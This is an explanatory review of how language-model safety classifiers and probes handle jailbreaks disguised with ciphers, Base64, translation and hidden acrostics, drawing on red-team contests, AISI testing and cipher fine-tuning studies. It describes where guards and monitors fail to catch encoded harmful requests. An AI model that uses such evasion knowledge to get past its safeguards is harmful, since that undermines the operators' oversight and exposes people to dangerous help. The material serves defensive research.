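The team measured false positives on ordinary conversations and chemistry questions, not on harmless text in the held-out encodings. The results therefore don't rule out that the classifier simply blocks encoded text. If one conversation in 1,000 contained harmless encoded text, blocking every such conversation would add only 0.1 percentage points to the refusal rate.

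The output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones, but this wasn't remarkable generalisation. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. First, the transformations were new to the input classifier, but an output classifier reads only the answers, which may have been much like those in its training data. If someone asks "When is the meeting?" in a new code and the model replies "The meeting is at noon" in plain English, an output classifier can recognise the reply without decoding the question. Second, the held-out attacks were more likely to spoil the model's answers, and the spoiled answers probably looked more suspicious.

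The input classifiers give better evidence. Across five model sizes, larger classifiers caught more attacks and had a smaller gap between their detection rates on familiar and held-out attacks. The coverage claim predicts this because it depends on capable models learning general operations from examples.

Sharma and colleagues also invited people to attack an earlier version of the system, with prizes of up to $15,000. About 183 participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying and submitted 113 reports. No participant got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

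These attackers could adapt, and some tried encodings. But the most successful reports mainly exploited the way the team graded answers, so the contest is weak evidence of how far a determined attacker would have got by inventing codes. The version they attacked also had the 44% refusal rate, and a filter that strict can stop many codes just by refusing anything unusual.

### Reading the answer with the question

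Cunningham and colleagues switched to exchange classifiers partly to catch encoded answers, but their measurements of the new systems cover attacks of all kinds. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
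| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The production version's result could be partly luck, because the counts are small. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three systems that read the exchange had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts combined, against 13 in 695,000 for the original, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison still isn't exact, because the team changed the questions and prizes between rounds.

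No participant in the prize programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer every question in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much disguises reduce the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. With two disguises that broke up the request and obscured the answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who uses such a disguise therefore gets worse answers even when the classifier misses them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difference between the two scores suggests other disguises might reduce accuracy less.

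Some comparisons used about 7,000 exchanges from participants whose attempts were not in the training data. This prevents a classifier from doing well by memorising one person's habits. The encodings may still be familiar, since two people can independently think of Morse code.

### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how quickly a defender can recover after a new attack appears. The defender sees a few successful examples, has a language model write 1,000 variations on each type of attack, and uses them to update the defence. The team tested this on six attack strategies against three language models, all guarded by Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier.

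Fine-tuning the guard worked best of the five methods. Training it on one example of each strategy cut the success rate of further attacks of the same form by 99.6%, and that of altered forms by 93.6%. The share of the original success rate that remained was therefore 16 times as large for altered forms (6.4%) as for familiar ones (0.4%).

In a second method, a language model wrote search patterns that matched the known attacks. This method also worked well on familiar forms but lost much more of its effectiveness on altered ones. The generated variations helped the fine-tuned guard, lowering its average attack success rate across both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%.

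Only one of the six strategies relied mainly on ciphers. The guard's examples used a letter shift or numeric character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. Some of the other altered attacks included encodings or misspellings, but the headline figures average over all six strategies.

Morse code was missing from the examples but is common in the text language models learn from, so this is a mild test of how the guard handles unfamiliar encodings. Peng and colleagues measured false positives on ordinary chatbot queries, and a guard that had learned to block every cipher would also have had few false positives on those.

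Peng and colleagues' results are most relevant to replenishment. If one example is enough to stop most attacks of the same type, an attacker with a new disguise has less time to use it. The researchers assume, though, that the operator can identify successful attacks afterwards.

### New keys and a new family

One public study reports results for new keys and a new family of ciphers separately. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) examined models that customers had taught a cipher through fine-tuning, so that the key was in the model's weights. They dropped two ciphers because the fine-tuned model could not write harmful answers in them, so the remaining ciphers meet the decoding condition.

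Their main defence was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. They trained one probe on models that had learned four ciphers and tested it on models that had learned three others. They compared it with a Claude model instructed to watch for hidden messages and with OpenAI's moderation filter. The table gives the share of harmful encoded prompts that each caught.

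| Cipher | Relation to the probe's training | Probe | Claude | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two substitution tables | Seen | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Third substitution table | New key | 96.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Numeric character codes | Seen | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Words hidden in verse | Seen | 100% | 45.8% | 0% |
| Words hidden elsewhere in verse | Close variant | 99.3% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
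| Grid cipher | New family | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |

The probe did slightly better on the new family than on the new key, but the new family, a grid cipher, was closely related to the training ciphers. The grid cipher replaces each letter with its row and column in a square, so a given letter always gets the same code. The probe had already trained on one cipher that replaced letters with other letters and another that replaced characters with numbers. The test therefore provides hardly any evidence about encodings that work differently, such as one whose key changes from letter to letter.

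A more serious problem with the controls is that every encoded prompt in the test was harmful and every harmless prompt was in plain text. A probe that had learned only to flag encoded text could have achieved the same scores.

Claude was instructed to treat ciphered content as unsafe, and it caught 100% of the messages that looked like gibberish, whatever the cipher. Its score fell sharply only when the hidden message looked like poetry. The 100% scores therefore don't establish that Claude decoded anything.

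The same doubt applies to another of the study's findings. A probe trained only on plain text was poor at catching harmful prompts in unfamiliar ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training data greatly improved it. The probe may have learned to recognise harmful content regardless of encoding, as the coverage claim would suggest, or it may have learned to flag encoded text. Testing the probe on harmless messages in the same ciphers would distinguish the two explanations.

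Youstra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attackers. Their study, Peng and colleagues' study, and Sharma and colleagues' automated test each fail to meet at least one of the four conditions, so there is still no clean public measurement of how well a language-model classifier handles whole families that are new to it.

### Using the model's own understanding

A probe can use any information the model has computed about a message. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested whether this helps with five ciphers, including substitution, reordering and numeric codes. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

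The probes scored about 60% before the model had learned the ciphers and 98.85% after fine-tuning taught the model to read them, although nobody had retrained the probes. This is better evidence than a high score from a probe trained on harmful ciphers, which could have learned merely that encoded text is usually harmful. The result also fits the parity argument, because the probes became useful once the model could decode the messages and needed no cipher examples of their own.

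Probes also reduce the problem of unequal computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A probe can thus use a large model's decoding ability with almost no extra computation. Probes don't help with messages between two people, because the operator has no access to the receiver's thoughts.

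Two other studies look for ciphers that someone has taught a model through fine-tuning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. The add-on's training examples included nothing that resembled a cipher. The paper then tested it on nine models, each taught a different cipher. The hidden behaviour appeared among the five best guesses in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. Such an audit can warn an operator about a model, but it doesn't classify individual messages.

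*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for written instructions that approximate the effect of training on a dataset. For models that had already learned the cipher, the search recovered harmful instructions from encoded training data. As a control, the study included a model that had never learned the cipher, on which the encoded data should have no effect. This tests whether the result depends on decoding rather than on some visible feature of the data.

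### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by trying to get past them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, for every system they tested, its experts found an attack that worked across a range of harmful requests. They also compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's biology safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's.

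These figures cover attacks of all kinds. The expert found a public attack and applied it to the first model but had to invent one for the second, so some of the 40-fold difference arises because inventing an attack takes longer than looking one up. If someone had published the second attack, the next person might have needed only minutes to use it.

The improvement was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that took the institute's team about five hours to jailbreak on biology, but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in defences. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in their robustness.

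This is good evidence that investing in safeguards can make attacks more expensive. At $100 an hour, the expert's time would cost about $17 for the first model and at least $700 for the second. That might stop someone who wants a single answer, and longer attempts give the operator more chances to notice. But the experts still succeeded every time, so even the better-defended systems did not stop every attack that skilled people could devise. Safeguards can still be useful, because most would-be attackers have less skill, time or money than a government team.

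Attacks can also become easier again. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives newer figures for what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, four models were tested under identical conditions. Testers could get such help from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Resisting one test doesn't make a system unbreakable, since other researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June.

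In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it designed the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests in order to leave a wider safety margin. It also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass, but that claim depends on what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an attacker claimed success soon after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real bypass.

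None of these figures isolates the time spent on encodings. An expert who needs seven hours may spend none of them on encodings. AISI does mention that a more capable model could be easier to attack if, for example, it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. To learn whether new encodings are becoming harder to find, testers would have to time that search separately and repeat it after the developer has trained the classifier on the encodings they found the first time.

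## Defences that do not depend on listing encodings

If attackers can always invent another encoding, a developer might prefer a defence that doesn't need to know which one they used. It could refuse any text that looks unlike normal traffic, as Song and colleagues proposed for web servers. It could turn every text into plain language before judging it, much as an emulator lets malware decrypt itself. Or it could examine the model's answer and internal computations, where the content has to reappear if the model acts on it. How many new encodings attackers can invent then matters less than how many honest users the defence blocks, how well it can decode, and whether it can observe the model that receives the text.

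### Why a classifier sometimes has to abstain

A classifier that must label every text can't guarantee anything against an attacker who can send any text. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues give two reasons in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). The attacker can send texts so unlike the training data that the data doesn't determine their labels, or can find one mistake and repeat it, as in Goodfellow's calculation. The classifier must therefore be able to abstain, which in practice means blocking the text or sending it for review.

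The defence also needs a rule for when to abstain. Suppose a classifier reduces every text to a single number, texts are disallowed if their numbers fall in some unknown range, and all 1,000 training examples are harmless. Those examples split the number line into 1,001 gaps, and the disallowed range could lie in any of them. Abstaining in every gap would block nearly all future traffic, but passing everything would let an attacker send any number of disallowed texts.

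The classifier can solve this problem by using unlabelled copies of the incoming texts. When ordinary users send another 1,000 texts, a single gap will almost never receive more than 20 of them. The classifier can therefore abstain on texts in any gap that receives more than 20 and pass the rest. Since the disallowed range fits inside one gap, at most 20 disallowed texts get through, whatever the attacker does.

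### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class C of classifiers with VC dimension d. It starts with n labelled training texts and n unlabelled incoming texts, and works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled texts.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on every training text, find the one that disagrees with h on the most incoming texts.
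3. Refuse every text on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining texts until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the incoming texts.

The search in the second step requires only ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training text, with the label h gives it, and one copy of each remaining incoming text, with the opposite of the label h gives it. The algorithm uses the classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the incoming texts, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

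The proof assumes that the correct classifier f belongs to C. Then h labels every training text correctly, so it agrees with f on all of them, and f is always a candidate in the second step. If h mislabelled more than a share ε of the remaining texts, f would disagree with it on every mislabelled text, and the algorithm would continue. Rejectron also never refuses a training text, so it rarely refuses new texts from the same source.

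With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of incoming texts that Rejectron mislabels and the share of ordinary texts that it refuses are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

This is the Õ(√(d/n)) guarantee, where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. It holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the classifier h and the algorithm before choosing what to send.

For d = 100 and a million texts of each kind, the bound is about 6.5%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take roughly 6.7 billion texts of each kind. In ordinary learning, where the incoming texts come from the same source as the training data, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, because no algorithm can keep errors and refusals together below a constant times √(d/n). Halving the total therefore takes four times as much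 labelled training data and four times as much unlabelled incoming data.

In a small experiment with handwritten letters, a simulated attacker took one misread example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 nearly identical copies. An existing method that decides when to abstain without seeing the incoming data had an error rate of 77%. A simplified variant of Rejectron, which learns to tell the training images from the incoming ones, kept both errors and abstentions low at suitable settings.

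Rejectron works on batches. A social network could run it every evening and take down what it finds, but a chatbot will have answered most requests by then.

### Texts with no fixed label

The guarantee requires the correct label of a text to be the same in training and in use. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, where legality depends only on the image itself. Encoded text often breaks this requirement. The correct label for "water the ferns" depends on whether the sender is using a private codebook, so no function f can determine it from the phrase alone.

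If the classifier can read an encoding's definition in the conversation, the conversation again determines the label. But f must also belong to C, so some classifier in C must apply every such definition correctly.

The guarantee weakens quickly when this is only nearly true. Suppose the best classifier in C misclassifies a share η of the training texts and the same share of the incoming texts. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee error and refusal rates both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. Anthropic's production system flags 0.05% of traffic, and guaranteeing rates that low would require η to be at most two in a million.

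### What refusing unusual text costs

Rejectron's limit on refusals protects only people whose messages resemble the training data, so it doesn't protect someone who writes in a rare language or pastes in a genetic sequence. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusals could affect some groups more than others, and could give developers an excuse not to collect representative data.

Harmless encoded text is common. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each disguise in its list of risks with a harmless counterpart, such as decoding "Hello World" from Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), asking why web addresses contain "%20", or practising Chinese pronunciation in Roman letters. A filter that rejects any text that looks encoded would block all of these.

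A simple filter of this kind measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is on average according to a language model. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested one with a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 1%. The filter flagged 26.75% of 2,000 safe prompts and only 28.67% of disguised unsafe ones. The low detection rate is partly due to the choice of disguises, since only three of the ten were encodings or translations and the others wrapped the request in ordinary language or program code. That choice does not explain the false alarms, because the safe prompts were in plain English.

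Some current classifiers seem to let unreadable text through. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 encodings on two openly available guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful messages in any genuine cipher, and both showed little sign of reacting to text merely because it looked encoded.

Abstaining disrupts users much less if it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic. More than 99% of the people whose messages got the second check would therefore never have noticed it. However, that first stage screens for harmful content, and one that screened for unusual text might send on a different share of traffic.

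### Decoding before judging

Normalisation converts different versions of a text to one standard form, as when a spam filter turns look-alike characters into plain letters. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) applies the same idea by translating prompts from more than 100 languages into English before classifying them.

Yang and colleagues' system does the same for two encodings and one language. It first tries to decode the input as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. If not, it tries every alphabet shift and keeps a result that language-detection software recognises as English. A version of Llama Guard 3 then judges the decoded text. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts caught.

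| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 alone | With decoding and extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Alphabet shift | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Some of this improvement came from fine-tuning the guard on examples of the same disguises. Across all ten disguises, decoding alone raised the detection rate from 57.65% to 76.23%, and fine-tuning alone raised it to 92.31%. False alarms on plain English rose from 0.13% to 1.12%. Yang and colleagues did not test harmless encoded text or unfamiliar encodings.

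This design still depends on a list of encodings, even if each entry covers a whole family. By shifting letters, it can decode "phhw dw qrrq" as "meet at noon", but it can't decode "kuub rb sccs", which encodes the same phrase with an arbitrary substitution table. Short texts can also have more than one reading. Shifting "cheer" by seven letters gives "jolly", so a program that stops at the first English word it finds may choose the wrong one.

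A developer can avoid listing encodings by asking a capable language model to restate each message in plain language, using any definitions in the conversation. This defence works for any encoding the model can read, including new ones. But the small models usually used as guards can't read many encodings. Zhang and colleagues found that the general-purpose model underlying Llama Guard 3 could not decode 12 of their 19 encodings at all, and the one underlying WildGuard could not decode 14.

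A more capable decoder costs more to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service. Using such a decoder only on the 5.5% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' first stage passes on would bring the extra cost closer to 5.5%, provided the first stage could pick out the texts that need decoding.

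### Checking the answer and the activations

Operators can sometimes avoid decoding the request, because an output classifier only has to read the answer. They can also check the model's actions, since an assistant that books a room for twelve o'clock has to enter the time into the booking system in a standard form, whatever code the user wrote in. If the model also answers in code, the output classifier works only if it also reads the user's instructions for the code and can use them to decode the answer.

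Even when both sides are in code, the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may give the content away. The argument has three steps:

1. A model that acts on an encoded message responds differently depending on what the message means.
2. Its response comes entirely from its activations, so these must carry the meaning at some point.
3. If the model represents that meaning in the same way as it does for plain text, a probe trained on plain text can detect it.

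The first two steps follow from how these networks compute. Only experiments can settle the third. A linear probe turns a list of activations h into a score,

score = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the number b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a low score is ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it.

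*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* provides the best evidence for the third step. The probes' scores rose sharply once the model had learned to read the ciphers. The top score on enciphered text was 98.85%, close to the 99.90% on plain text, so the ciphers made detection only slightly worse. One of the paper's training sets included other kinds of disguised conversation, which may have helped.

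*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports less encouraging results. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly until the researchers added one family of ciphers to its training data. The design of the probes might explain the difference. This probe used a single layer of the model at the last token, while the more successful ones combined many layers and used evidence from throughout the text. Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes worked best when they used every layer.

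### Are the probes reading the content?

A probe can score well on encoded text without detecting its meaning. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on plain text, then applied them to the activations of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as the models processed encoded messages. By a standard significance test, the probes seemed to detect harmful content in 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and in 12 for WildGuard.

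Closer checks eliminated most of these results. Harmful and harmless prompts in the test set differed in length, and encoding preserved the difference, so a probe could score well by measuring length alone. Correcting for length reduced the counts to 6 and 7. The team then set a minimum score using encodings that the underlying models couldn't decode at all, which left 4 for each guard. When they tested the probes on encoded versions of prompts the probes hadn't been trained on, the counts fell to 3 and 4, and the highest score fell from 0.985 to 0.845 because the probe had partly been recognising individual prompts.

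In early results, the probe flagged 77 of 100 messages encoded with an alphabet shift as harmful, and Llama Guard 3 blocked none of them. The probe must have been responding to something other than the harmful content, because the underlying model couldn't decode the cipher.

Zhang and colleagues class the genuine ciphers as unmeasured rather than concluding that probes fail on them, and a probe has nothing to find in a guard that can't decode the message. Their criticism doesn't explain the jump to 98.85% in the other study, because the encoded texts were the same length before and after the model learned the ciphers.

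They did find one surface-level disguise for which one guard passed about 8 of 100 messages and the other about 7, even though the guards' activations carried the harmful content. Better decoding would not have helped with those messages. The developer would have to train the guard to act on information already in its activations.

Probes have trouble with other kinds of unfamiliar input too. Google uses probes to monitor Gemini for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues report that, during development, a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks inside very long ones. A better design cut this to 3% but still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, missed 21% of the same attacks. None of this work tested the probes on encodings specifically, and the *Segment-Level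 Coherence* study did not test attackers who design messages to mislead the probe.

False positives also remain a problem. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also flagged more harmless science questions than their separate classifiers did. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) offers a reason: harmful requests tend to score higher than their own harmless counterparts, but the two groups' scores overlap, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocks more legitimate ones.

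Using probes and classifiers together is part of the remedy. Cunningham and colleagues found that mistakes overlapped less between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Their production system therefore takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

A model can also pass on a message without decoding it. If a user asks an assistant to post "kuub rb sccs" on a noticeboard, the assistant only has to copy the letters. The message is meant for whoever reads the noticeboard, and the assistant's activations need not contain its meaning.

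### One message in three forms

Suppose an operator forbids its assistant from arranging meetings, and a user tries to get it to act on "meet at noon". The user can send the message plainly, shift each letter three places to get "phhw dw qrrq", or hide it in the first letters of "Most evenings Eva tends a tiny nursery of orange nasturtiums". The table shows what each defence should do.

| Defence | Plain | Ciphered | Hidden |
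|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unfamiliar text | Leaves it to an ordinary classifier, which catches it | Blocks it, along with harmless ciphers | Misses it, because the sentence looks normal |
| Decoding first | Catches it | Catches it after trying at most 25 shifts | Catches it if the conversation explains where to look |
| Checking the answer | Catches it if the answer is readable | Catches it if the answer is readable | Catches it if the answer is readable |
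| Reading activations | Catches it | Should catch it if the model has decoded it | Should catch it if the model has decoded it |

The fine-tuning study provides a rough test of the last two columns. Claude caught every cipher that looked like gibberish, but only 45.8% of the messages hidden at the start of lines of verse. The fine-tuned model, which knew the code, caught 87.4% of those hidden messages when asked to judge them. Knowing the code seems to have helped most where the text looked ordinary. But an operator can't rely on the fine-tuned model's judgement, because whoever taught it the code could also have trained it to give false verdicts.

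If the same user sends the message to a friend instead, there is no model to answer it or to probe, so the platform can only refuse the message or decode it. It can still handle the plain and shifted versions. It might find the hidden version by checking the first letters of every sentence people send, but each extra place it checks makes it more likely to find accidental words in innocent texts. If the friends use a secret key and a perfectly secure method of hiding, checking more places won't help, and the platform will deliver the message.
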